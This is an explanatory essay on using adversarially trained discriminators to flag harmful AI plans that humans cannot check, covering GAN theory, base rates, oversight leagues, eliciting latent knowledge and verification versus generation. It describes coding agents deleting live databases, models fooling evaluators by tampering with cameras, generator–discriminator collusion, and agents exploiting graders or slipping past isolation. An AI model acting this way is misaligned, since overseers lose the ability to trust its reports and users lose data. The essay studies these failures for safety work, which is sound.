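# Training Discriminators Against Adversaries to Detect Harmful AI Plans That Humans Cannot Check

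## What generators, discriminators and plans are

In machine learning, a discriminator is a model that scores outputs to sort them into two classes, such as real and synthetic images or honest and fraudulent emails. AI safety researchers have proposed using a discriminator to score how likely an AI system's plans are to do harm, so that plans with high scores are not carried out. The proposal concerns plans that are too long or too technical for any person to judge. To strengthen the discriminator, developers would train it against an adversary, typically another model that is rewarded whenever the discriminator approves a harmful plan.

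Small versions of this difficulty already occur. In early 2026, the software engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The plan described in his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, was to move the static site to Amazon's storage, move the domain records, put the new version on a subdomain, and switch over once everything worked. None of these steps looks dangerous, but during a clean-up of duplicates, a command in Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy whole server set-ups, erased the live network, services and database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform on the same infrastructure. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete.

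Reading the plan would not have been enough, because the harm depended on how the laptop was configured. "Remove the duplicates" is a sensible instruction on a correctly configured laptop, but on this one it destroyed years of course data. Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to cover it in his own courses, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview on the site of Rootly, a software vendor. Still, a person could have judged the plan correctly. Anyone who knew about the laptop could have stopped it, and Tom's Hardware reported that Claude had advised against putting both sites on shared infrastructure.

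PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in a similar way in April 2026. Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, the copy that developers use for tests. The cloud provider kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so one call deleted both in nine seconds. A reader would have needed to know how the provider arranges its storage to see that the call was harmful.

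*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case, a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. The system searches over sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted camera footage looks best to people. People judge the footage because many of the sequences are too complicated for them to follow. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce footage as good as one that stops a thief. Extra cameras help, but a capable enough system might plan around all of them.

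People can understand a plan well and still miss its harm. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone asks a language model for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage, finds that the design works, and shares it online. The design is also easy to convert into a bomb. The model would have answered a question about this, but nobody thought to ask. A commenter on the essay objected that the story is about the spread of dangerous technology rather than a misaligned AI. That seems right, but a discriminator for harmful plans would still have to catch the design.

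### The basic terms

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that an AI system proposes or begins in order to reach a goal. The definition includes plans already begun because coding agents often carry out the first steps before anyone has seen the last ones. The *generator* is the model that produces plans, or other outputs, for something else to judge. The *discriminator* is a trained model that scores how likely an output is to be harmful or false. A *checker* is any person, discriminator or ordinary algorithm that judges an output.

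The *ground truth* is whether an output is actually harmful or correct, whatever score a checker gives it. A checker makes a *miss*, or false negative, when it passes a harmful output, and raises a *false alarm*, or false positive, when it flags a harmless one. *Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs chosen, by people or another model, because they make it err. The hope is that a discriminator trained on its worst mistakes will make fewer of them.

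### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known contest between a generator and a discriminator comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other and compared them to counterfeiters and police. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. (A high score here means "genuine". A discriminator for plans usually runs the other way, with a high score for harm.)

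Each network has a loss, a quantity that training pushes down. The discriminator's loss is the standard one for a two-class problem:

L_D = −½ · average of log D(x) over real samples − ½ · average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated samples

It falls when real samples score near 1 and generated samples near 0. The simplest loss for the generator is the same quantity with the sign reversed, L_G = −L_D, so that one side gains exactly what the other loses. In practice this works badly. Early in training the generated images are poor, the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the generator gets almost no gradient, the signal that indicates which way to change. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) therefore gives a second version:

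L_G = −½ · average of log D(G(z))

Both versions reward the generator for the discriminator's mistakes, but they differ greatly in strength. When the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real, the second loss is 99 times steeper than the first. These slopes are taken with respect to the discriminator's raw score, which the network then converts into a probability.

What would a perfect discriminator do against a fixed generator? Take one possible image x, and say that the real data produce it with probability density a and the generator with density b. The discriminator has to choose a number y that makes a·log y + b·log(1 − y) as large as possible. The slope of that expression, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero when y = a/(a + b). Doing this for every x gives the best possible discriminator:

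D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_generator(x))

An image three times as likely to come from the real data as from the generator gets a discriminator score of 0.75. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) expresses this as a density ratio, which the discriminator has to estimate from samples because neither density is available to it.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, against the best possible discriminator, the generator minimises −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, here p_data and p_generator. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the generator does best when it reproduces the distribution of real data exactly. D(x) is then one half for every image. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. *Mathematical Programming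 in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for global convergence do not hold for actual neural networks, and that joint training can be unstable.

### Why oversight needs a different ending

In image generation, a discriminator stuck at one half is a sign of success. Developers usually want the generator, and an image that nobody can tell from a photograph is as good as a photograph for most uses. The discriminator is no longer needed once it can't tell forgeries from originals. In oversight, the discriminator has to stay ahead of the generator, because a harmful plan that nobody can tell from a safe one is still harmful.

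*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) froze a generator, trained a fresh discriminator against it, and found that the generator's gradient under the original loss shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. This is a serious problem for image generation because the generator stops learning. An overseer could take only slight reassurance from an adversary stalling this way, because a vanished gradient means that small changes to the present generator barely change its loss, and a quite different sort of plan might still get through. A stalled adversary also stops supplying the examples that were supposed to strengthen the discriminator.

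The formula for the best discriminator also applies to plans, with harmful and safe plans in place of real and generated images. Where harmful and safe plans look alike to the discriminator, it can only output how common each kind is. For example, the deletion call at PocketOS would have been harmless on a volume that held only test data. Training can't enable a discriminator to separate those two situations if its only input is the call. It also needs the facts that distinguish them, such as where the provider keeps its backups.

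The other problem is labelling plans as harmful or safe. In a generative adversarial network, the training program can label samples without anyone inspecting them, because each label depends only on whether the sample came from the data or the generator. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021), for example, labels data 1 and the generator's samples 0. A plan's origin does not settle whether it is harmful, because generators produce many safe plans and people write harmful ones. Someone has to establish the label by judging the plan, running it in an isolated environment, or building the plan around a known harm.

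Christiano and colleagues observe that people would often mislabel the plans that matter most, and consider training only on easy cases, where a weak AI system acts and any tampering is obvious. Two models would fit those labels equally well: one that reports what happened to the diamond, and one that reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. The models agree on every easy case but differ on the hard ones, and if the human labels contain any mistakes, the second fits the data better. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the labels do not rule out the second model, not that training would find it.

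Adversarial training does not solve this problem. When the adversary finds a harmful plan that the discriminator judges safe, that plan is useful for training only if somebody knows it is harmful. If people cannot tell either, they label the plan "safe" in the training data, and the discriminator learns to repeat its mistake.

### How to score a discriminator

A discriminator gives each plan a score, and its operators choose a threshold above which a plan is flagged. The miss rate is the share of harmful plans that score below the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless plans that score above it. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. To compare discriminators without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of harmful plans caught against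 the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, while a discriminator that gives every plan a score of one half has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

None of these numbers reflects how rare harmful plans are. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system proposes 1,000,000 plans and 100 of them are harmful. The discriminator catches 99% of harmful plans and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones.

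| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

About 1% of the 10,098 flagged plans are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, about 99% of the same discriminator's flags would have been correct. For even half of the flags to be correct in the larger population, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about one in ten thousand. In many fields, a person would review the flagged cases and discard the false alarms. Here, that would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes per plan, and the reviewer may still be unable to tell which plans are harmful, which is why the discriminator was built.

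The AUROC can hide the same problem. One discriminator might rank every harmful plan above 99% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 1%. Its AUROC is 0.99, and it can't catch any harmful plan without also flagging 9,999 harmless ones. Another might rank 99 of the 100 harmful plans above every harmless plan and the last one at the very bottom. Its AUROC is also 0.99, but it catches 99 harmful plans with no false alarms and catches the last only if it flags all million plans. Which discriminator is preferable depends on how much damage one missed plan can do.

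A miss rate is also an average over some collection of plans, and an adversary does not choose from that collection at random. If each harmful attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, a generator with 100 attempts would get at least one through about 63% of the time. A generator that learns from the discriminator's scores could succeed more often by producing plans similar to those that score well. In the extreme case, called *overoptimisation*, the score keeps improving while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

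Whether a discriminator can substitute for human judgment of plans therefore depends on four questions. Is recognising a bad plan easier than producing a good one? Does adversarial training make a discriminator reliable in general, or only better at detecting the attacks it was trained on? Can simpler discriminators be used to verify more capable ones, level by level, in a chain that ends with a person? Which harms does a discriminator fail to detect?

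## Proposed training schemes and the objections to them

At least four proposals describe how developers could train a checker against an adversary. They differ mainly in where the labels come from and how much of the generator the checker can access. All four are supported by arguments rather than by trained systems.

### Relaxed adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has to produce an input on which the model misbehaves. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) deals with inputs that no adversary can produce. Its main example, which Hubinger credits to Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An adversary can't build that input during training, but somebody may publish the factors years later, while the model is in use.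 The model can check for the factors with one multiplication, so easy checking helps it misbehave rather than helping its overseer catch it.

Hubinger's adversary therefore only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to turn up in use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty on the model is roughly the product of the two, for the worst description α that the adversary can find:

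penalty ≈ max over α of P(α occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α)

A description with a 1% chance of coming true and a 50% chance of setting off harm would give a penalty of 0.005. The bar for acceptable behavior is deliberately low, so honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable.

This scheme trains the generator and has no separate discriminator. In the simplest version, the overseer is a person who can consult the model and whose risk estimates replace labels. The overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can construct, so the estimates have to come from inspecting the model's internals. For this to work, a low estimate must mean that the risk really is low. For every dangerous model, the adversary must be able to find a description that makes the overseer doubtful. There must also be some safe, capable model transparent enough to convince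 an overseer who doubts by default. Hubinger considers this last condition the most critical, and sees little chance for the approach without much better tools for inspecting models.

A long record of good behaviour is a weak substitute for these training schemes. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n training inputs, and that inputs in training and in use are independent draws from one distribution. Starting from a uniform prior over the model's rate of acceptable behaviour, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next m inputs is m/(n + m + 1). After a million training inputs without an unacceptable act, that chance is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs and about 50% over the next million. These figures do not apply to a model that misbehaves in response to something that appears in use but not in training, such as a later date or the factors of RSA-2048.

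*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares this design with one in which the overseer only inspects the model occasionally. With occasional inspections, a model could become deceptive between them and then hide it. Training directly on the overseer's verdict discourages deception from the start, but it can also produce a model that passes the check only because training rewarded passing.

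### Oversight leagues

An oversight league trains an agent (the generator) and an evaluator (the discriminator) against each other, and gives the evaluator extra training to keep it ahead of the agent. The idea comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which trained against a league of opponents that specialised in finding weaknesses.

The design rests on five assumptions. First, people will not write down human values exactly before they deploy very powerful AI, so any evaluator will be an approximation. Second, a sufficiently capable agent can game any evaluator that stays fixed. Third, human judges cannot improve fast enough to keep up. Fourth, an evaluator can stay ahead of the agent while the agent still learns from it, as the success of generative adversarial networks suggests. Fifth, even a brief lead for the agent would be catastrophic, because the agent could use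 it to make its advantage permanent.

| Training signal | Side it trains | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Present opponents | Both | Each side faces the newest version of the other |
| Past opponents | Both | Each side faces a mixture of older versions, so that it doesn't forget old tricks or weaknesses |
| Future opponents | Evaluator | Developers simulate the next few updates and adjust the evaluator so that the agent can't easily counter it |
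| Adversarial examples | Evaluator | Small changes to an input, chosen to cause the largest error |
| Contrastive dreaming | Evaluator | Large changes to an input, chosen to raise its score as far as possible; the result becomes an example of something bad |

Contrastive dreaming is named after DeepDream, a technique that alters an image to increase a classifier's score for a category such as "dog". The resulting image doesn't look like a real dog. An evaluator trained to reject its own "dreams" should lose some of its stranger preferences.

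People supply the positive examples once, as a fixed set of good behaviour or good outcomes. The negative examples come from the agent's attempts and from dreaming. The scheme assumes that everything the agent produces is bad, so people don't have to judge plans they can't follow. But if the agent proposed an excellent plan, the evaluator would learn to reject excellent plans.

The evaluator may receive the agent's behaviour or a prediction of its consequences. It may also have tools for looking inside the agent, and giving these only to the evaluator would help preserve its lead. The evaluator must never fall behind, but if its lead is too large the agent can stop learning, as happens to generators in image generation when the discriminator is too strong. It isn't clear how developers would measure the lead while both sides are changing.

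### A task score with a penalty for being caught

A shorter sketch stays closer to the original generative adversarial network. Developers choose a task with an automatic score, then write special cases in which a deceptive answer scores higher than the honest one. In a programming task, for example, code that prints the expected test results might beat an honest repair that still fails one test. The developers split these cases into a training set and a test set. The discriminator learns to detect deception on the training set, while the generator receives the task score on the test set, minus a penalty whenever the discriminator catches it cheating. Test cases arrive a few at a time and never repeat, so the discriminator can't memorise them. Developers can track progress on a further batch that neither network has seen.

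The labels are reliable because the developers built each case around a known deception. The discriminator may also get the generator's weights or its chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. But the generator can invent deceptions that the developers didn't think of, and the scheme works only if a discriminator trained on the developers' cases can spot those too. Testing it on the reserved batch can't show whether it can, because the developers also wrote those cases.

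One objection is that the penalty could teach the generator to cheat more subtly. A discriminator with access to the generator's internal states could check more than its answers, but the generator might then learn to produce internal states that merely look honest. That would be worse in one respect, because developers would have trained away the evidence they were relying on.

### A supervisor that shares the planner's model

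The planner and its supervisor can also be two outputs of a single neural network. One output proposes plans, and the other answers questions about them, for example by giving a 30% chance that turning on a machine will lower the temperature in a room. A person asks the supervisor about a plan's effects and uses the answers to set the planner's reward. The same person probes the supervisor's answers, compares them with alternatives, and rewards the answer that seems most accurate. Both outputs learn from the same episodes and receive the same results from any tool the planner uses.

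The supervisor's answers only need to be as accurate as the beliefs that the planner's choices depend on. Sharing a network with the planner makes this plausible, because the supervisor can use whatever the planner has learned.

But the planner could become able to plan years ahead while the supervisor judges plans well only up to a day ahead. The planner could then propose something whose harm takes years to appear, and the supervisor would approve it. A defender of the scheme can reply that neither output has practised on plans that take years, so the planner must be generalising from shorter ones, and the supervisor has the same network and data to generalise from. People who expect the supervisor to lag should therefore be able to name a mechanism, but the reply doesn't establish that the supervisor keeps up. The two outputs are rewarded for different things, so training could improve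 one faster than the other.

A second worry is that the planning may move out of the network and into notes, tools, or a successor system that the planner builds. The reply is that the supervisor can assess the decision to use a tool or build a successor before the planner acts on it. If the successor then turns out to be hard to control, the original problem has recurred one step later. The remaining problem is that the planner may rely on a fact that the supervisor doesn't report.

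### Learning the wrong rule

Any finite set of labelled plans is consistent with many rules, and an evaluator may learn one that nobody intended. An oversight league is meant to eliminate the wrong rules by training the evaluator on increasingly hard negative examples. Image generation provides some evidence for and against this. Generated pictures end up far closer to photographs than to the noise they started from, but they can still contain telltale flaws.

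Christiano and colleagues used their vault example to examine one wrong rule in detail. In the example, developers add a reporter to the model that predicts the camera footage. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They assume that the predictor represents which object is at every point in space, while a person thinks more coarsely, in terms of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag, or out of the country.

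Two models fit the easy labels equally well. The honest one, the direct translator, would search the predictor's coordinates for the diamond and convert its position into one of the person's categories. The other, the human simulator, would ignore the coordinates and use only the footage.

| Plan | Predicted footage | The diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | Diamond on pedestal | On the pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
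| Leave the door open | Robber takes the diamond | In a robber's bag | "No" | "No" |
| Play the camera an old recording | Diamond on pedestal | In a robber's bag | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only plans like the first two. If training has produced the human simulator, playing a recording and locking the door both get a "yes", so a system that searches for plans with a "yes" may choose either. Giving the labellers more help lets them judge more plans correctly, but a reporter can also learn to imitate the conclusions of a well-equipped labeller, and it will then be wrong about the plans that still fool that labeller. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of enriching the data and argued that none of them solves the problem.

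*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument as a theorem. Its example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but they can't observe sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. The paper calls an agent robustly capable if it earns the best possible reward under every change in conditions. Both an honest agent and one that simulates the evaluation can meet this standard. A training strategy that doesn't distinguish between robustly capable agents may therefore produce either, even if all the training feedback is correct.

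The theorem seems to apply to a discriminator that answers "Is this plan harmful?" if its training depends only on whether its answers match the labels. Giving it more access to the generator would not change that, because training would still reward only the answers. But the theorem only rules out certainty that training will go right. It does not give the probability that training goes wrong, and it does not rule out strategies that examine how the discriminator arrives at its answers.

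Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, describes one such strategy. Two worlds can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can answer differently, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is actually happening. However, a reporter could be just as sensitive without being truthful if it answered easy questions correctly but swapped "yes" and "no" on the hard ones.

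Another approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was, and a label in the prompt stated the level of suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the stated level to zero, which the model had never seen. False agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled ones. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before.

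In a second experiment with political articles, the method raised the model's even-handedness after training on slanted text from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% it scored before that training. Both experiments were small, and the experimenters could describe the evaluator's faults accurately because they had introduced them. To use the method on plans that humans cannot judge, someone would first have to describe how badly people misjudge those plans.

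*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead relies on a distinction in the training language, which uses one form for facts ("the diamond is in the vault") and another for acts of communication ("a guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault"). A question in the factual form should elicit the predictor's own estimate, even about things nobody observed, because the predictor can combine familiar words into new statements. This reply covers only knowledge that the model can put into words. Friedl and colleagues also hold that their results apply to predictors that are not agents. The disagreement is about whether the factual form keeps its meaning where no one can check the answer. If "the diamond is in the vault" has come to mean "a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault", the problem remains even though the two forms look distinct.

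### Collusion

A generator and a discriminator might cooperate against the people who trained them. The argument that this can't happen in an oversight league is that the game is zero-sum. The discriminator earns reward for accurate scores, so it loses reward whenever it inflates the generator's score.

A network can do well in training by following an objective that matches the reward there but differs from it elsewhere. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* addresses this possibility because the model in its scheme helps to oversee itself, and a misaligned model would be a poor overseer. Hubinger suggests keeping earlier versions of the model that people trust. If a fault appears, a trusted version searches the saved versions for the point where the fault began, and training restarts from just before it. This works only if the overseer notices a fault before the model becomes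 able to deceive it.

This objection applies most strongly to the shared-model supervisor. Its two outputs depend on the same internal representations, so a single flaw could both produce a bad plan and lead the supervisor to approve it, without any coordination between the outputs. Using separate networks reduces this risk but loses the shared knowledge that motivated the design.

### Searching for the grader's mistakes

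An agent that chooses plans by their scores is also searching for plans whose scores are too high. Suppose every available plan is worth zero, and the grader adds a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of 10 plans gets about 1.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9, all of it error. A planner that has learned how the grader works can get even higher scores, because it doesn't have to find errors by chance.

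The objection applies to simple goals as much as to complicated ones. A grader that only has to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce still has flaws, and an agent whose only goal is a high grade has a reason to find them. Making the agent and the grader more capable together may not help, because the agent also gets better at misleading graders. Whether checking a plan is easier than producing one is a separate dispute, but any advantage the grader has from this shrinks when the agent designs the plan to defeat the check.

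Some people reply that real planners consider only a few of the possible plans, so they may never come across the ones that would fool the grader. But nothing ensures that the deceptive plans are among those the planner ignores. A better planner considers more good plans, and probably more deceptive ones too.

A stronger reply distinguishes an agent that tries to get a high score from an agent whose behaviour was shaped by training on the score. Even if a grader would give full marks for counterfeit money, an agent that never made any during training was never rewarded for it, and may simply have learned to do its job. But less extreme grading errors can still affect what the agent learns. If the grader slightly overvalued blue diamonds throughout training, the agent may have learned to favour blue, and could paint its diamonds when it finds blue paint.

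The objection is strongest against systems that use a grader's verdict as their goal when choosing plans, and the league deliberately trains its agent to exploit the evaluator. A discriminator that only blocks plans above a harm threshold creates less pressure to exploit it, because the planner gains nothing by lowering the score further once a plan passes. But a planner that keeps trying until a plan passes still selects for harmful plans that the discriminator misses, and the threshold's usefulness depends on what proportion of passing plans are actually safe.

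### Adding a second system to guard the first

Another objection is that even a clever scheme may leave people with two dangerous AIs, like asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Developers turn to an AI checker because people cannot see the relevant problems themselves, so if the checker fails, people cannot notice and recover. Listing known failures with a fix for each offers little reassurance, because the dangerous failure is probably one that nobody listed.

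Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts, for example by using error-correcting memory and duplicate copies of data to handle hardware faults. If three checkers each miss 10% of harmful plans and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of harmful plans get past all three. If their misses overlap, the figure can be as high as 10%. Hardware faults are often close to independent, and engineers can use information theory to calculate how much redundancy a given error rate requires. But an adversary looks for inputs that defeat all the checkers at once, and no comparable theory covers that case.

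One can also dispute the comparison, because the choice may be between two copies of one AI system and two rival systems with the same total capability. Voters and customers, for example, often do better when powerful parties compete for their approval. Such competition helps only while human approval is worth competing for, which is doubtful if the systems become far more capable than people.

How much danger a second system adds depends on what it can do. A discriminator that only outputs a number cannot take actions such as deleting a database, so its main danger is false assurance. Training it against future opponents is riskier, because developers would have to simulate an agent more capable than any they had yet trained, before the discriminator had learned to catch it. The proposal is to do this in an isolated environment, but a capable agent might get around that safeguard too.

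## Arguments over whether bad plans are easier to recognise than good ones are to produce

All four training schemes need a checker that stays ahead of the generator, which would be much easier to achieve if recognising a bad plan took less skill than producing a good one. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, gave "Evaluation is easier than generation" as a reason for optimism. He thought this was true of many fields, including alignment research.

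The strongest argument that bad plans are easier to recognise than good ones are to produce is that one fatal flaw is enough to ruin a plan. Its author has to get every step right, while a checker can reject it after finding one such flaw, without understanding the rest. Anyone who knew that PocketOS's backups shared a volume with its live data could have rejected the agent's deletion call, even without knowing how to fix the credential mismatch that led to it.

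If a checker detects each fatal flaw with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, it will reject a plan with five flaws 83% of the time, but a plan with one flaw only 30% of the time. Careless authors tend to leave several flaws, while an adversary has an incentive to leave just one.

The advantage also disappears when the checker has to approve a plan. The checker must then be confident that the plan has no fatal flaws, which is what whoever writes a good plan has to ensure. A discriminator can't avoid approving plans, because every plan it doesn't flag goes ahead.

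### Problems that are quick to check

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Finding out whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58 and 66 add up to exactly 130 could mean trying up to 63 selections, while checking that 23, 41 and 66 do takes two additions. With 40 numbers there are about a trillion selections, but checking a proposed one never takes more than 39 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, though when the numbers are large, every known method takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from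 their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast solution (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

This is weaker support than it looks. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it can't tell anyone how common such problems are. AI benchmarks are a selected sample too. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years are fast to check and have answers people agree on, and that others would have struggled to become popular. Wei's examples of tasks run in both directions:

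| Task | Producing an answer | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| A Sudoku puzzle | Many trials | A quick look at the rows, columns and boxes |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | One long addition | About the same work again |
| An essay full of factual claims | Writing it | Looking up every claim, which may take longer |
| A new diet, such as only bison and broccoli | One sentence | Years of study |

Many harmful plans are hard to check in advance because their effects appear only after somebody carries them out. Wei notes that preparation can make checking easier, as when programmers write thorough tests beforehand. But the preparation can take most of the effort. Cryptographers had to learn which attacks a cipher must withstand before they could judge AES, which is widely used. By one rough guess, designing AES took a tenth as much effort as acquiring that knowledge, and cryptographers still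 can't prove that AES is secure.

In NP problems, a "yes" answer has short evidence, but a "no" answer may not. Nobody knows a comparably short way to show that no selection from 40 large numbers reaches a given total. Showing that a plan is harmful is often like proving a "yes", since the flaw itself is the evidence, while showing that a plan is safe is more like proving a "no". For example, to establish that a plan contains no hidden message, a checker would have to rule out every way of hiding one.

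### Programs that halt

For some tasks, producing an example is trivial and checking an arbitrary one is impossible. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write one that halts: print "hello", then stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly say, for every possible program, whether it halts. Suppose such a checker existed. Somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the verdict is "halts" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong. (Rice's theorem extends this to a wide range of questions about what programs do.)

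The two tasks in this example are unequal, though, because the author writes one program of their choosing while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. An overseer of AI plans only has to judge the plans a generator offers, and can refuse any it can't verify. Similarly, a program checker could accept only programs made of simple steps with no loops or recursive calls, which always halt, and ask for simpler versions of the rest. It could also ask for a formal proof that a program halts, which is routine to check even when it was hard to find.

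A related reply is that checking never has to be harder than solving the same problem, because a checker can ignore the proposed evidence and solve the problem itself. That is true, but the checker must then be as capable as the solver, so the reply doesn't help people oversee something more capable than they are.

Refusal works only when the checker knows it is unsure, and the more dangerous plans are those that only seem clear. In the Underhanded C Contest, for example, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Those who think checking is easy reply that laypeople can recognise these tricks fairly quickly once somebody points them out. A second AI system could therefore look for flaws, and people would only have to confirm them.

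Their opponents answer that a trick nobody could recognise wouldn't appear in anyone's list of examples, so the lack of examples means little. In software there is a way around this, because someone who claims that a program is vulnerable can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. But confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none remain, so the overseer has to decide when the search has gone on long enough.

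### What refusal costs

A checker that rejects every loop also rejects most useful programs. Allowing loops that run a fixed number of times would recover many of them, but not all. One program that would still be rejected takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before stopping at 1. Mathematicians have found no starting number that makes it run forever, but they haven't proved that none exists. A strict checker would therefore have to reject any version of the program that accepts every positive whole number.

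Websites often make the same trade. Many let users format their posts in a simple language instead of HTML, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless. Losing some layouts is a small loss for users, but refusing AI plans could mean a far greater one.

Suppose a plan brings a benefit V if it is safe and does damage H if it is harmful, and the checker gives a probability p that it is harmful. Refusing is better on average when

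p × H > (1 − p) × V, or equivalently p > V / (V + H)

If a harmful plan would do 1,000 times as much damage as a safe plan would do good, the checker should refuse any plan with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it would do a million times as much, the limit is about one in a million. A checker that can't get its estimate of that chance below the limit for 60% of safe plans will refuse those plans. They probably include the most original ones, which people have the least experience judging and may have wanted the AI system to produce.

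### Many attempts against one checker

Refusing a plan also gives the generator a reason to submit another. With the same independent 1% chance of passing as before, the chance that at least one of 300 harmful plans passes is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the discriminator misses 0.1% of harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through in 300 independent attempts is still about 26%. To keep that chance below 5%, the discriminator could miss no more than about one harmful plan in 6,000.

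Independence is a strong assumption. If the 300 plans were small variations on one idea, the discriminator might flag all of them or none, and the chance of a miss would be closer to 1%.

Operators don't have to allow 300 attempts. If they shut the generator down the first time the discriminator catches a harmful plan, the chance that one gets through before then is 1%, and it rises to just under 10% if they wait for the tenth catch. But they would have to tell real catches from false alarms, which will greatly outnumber real catches if harmful plans are rare. A generator that can predict the discriminator's scores could also try out hundreds of plans internally and submit only the most promising one, so the operators would see a single attempt.

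### Research papers and household goods

Much of the disagreement is about which everyday experiences are the better guide to how hard it is to check the plans people actually want, because neither NP nor the halting problem determines that. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) holds that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every area of research and development. For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists who could never have devised general relativity can confirm that it explains what they observe. Testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one.

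Reviewers don't usually have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper, though defenders of easy checking point out that hardly anyone would feel competent to write one under that rule either. Auditors catch some fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it, and a fair chance of getting caught deters many people. Whether it would deter an AI system depends on what the system stands to lose.

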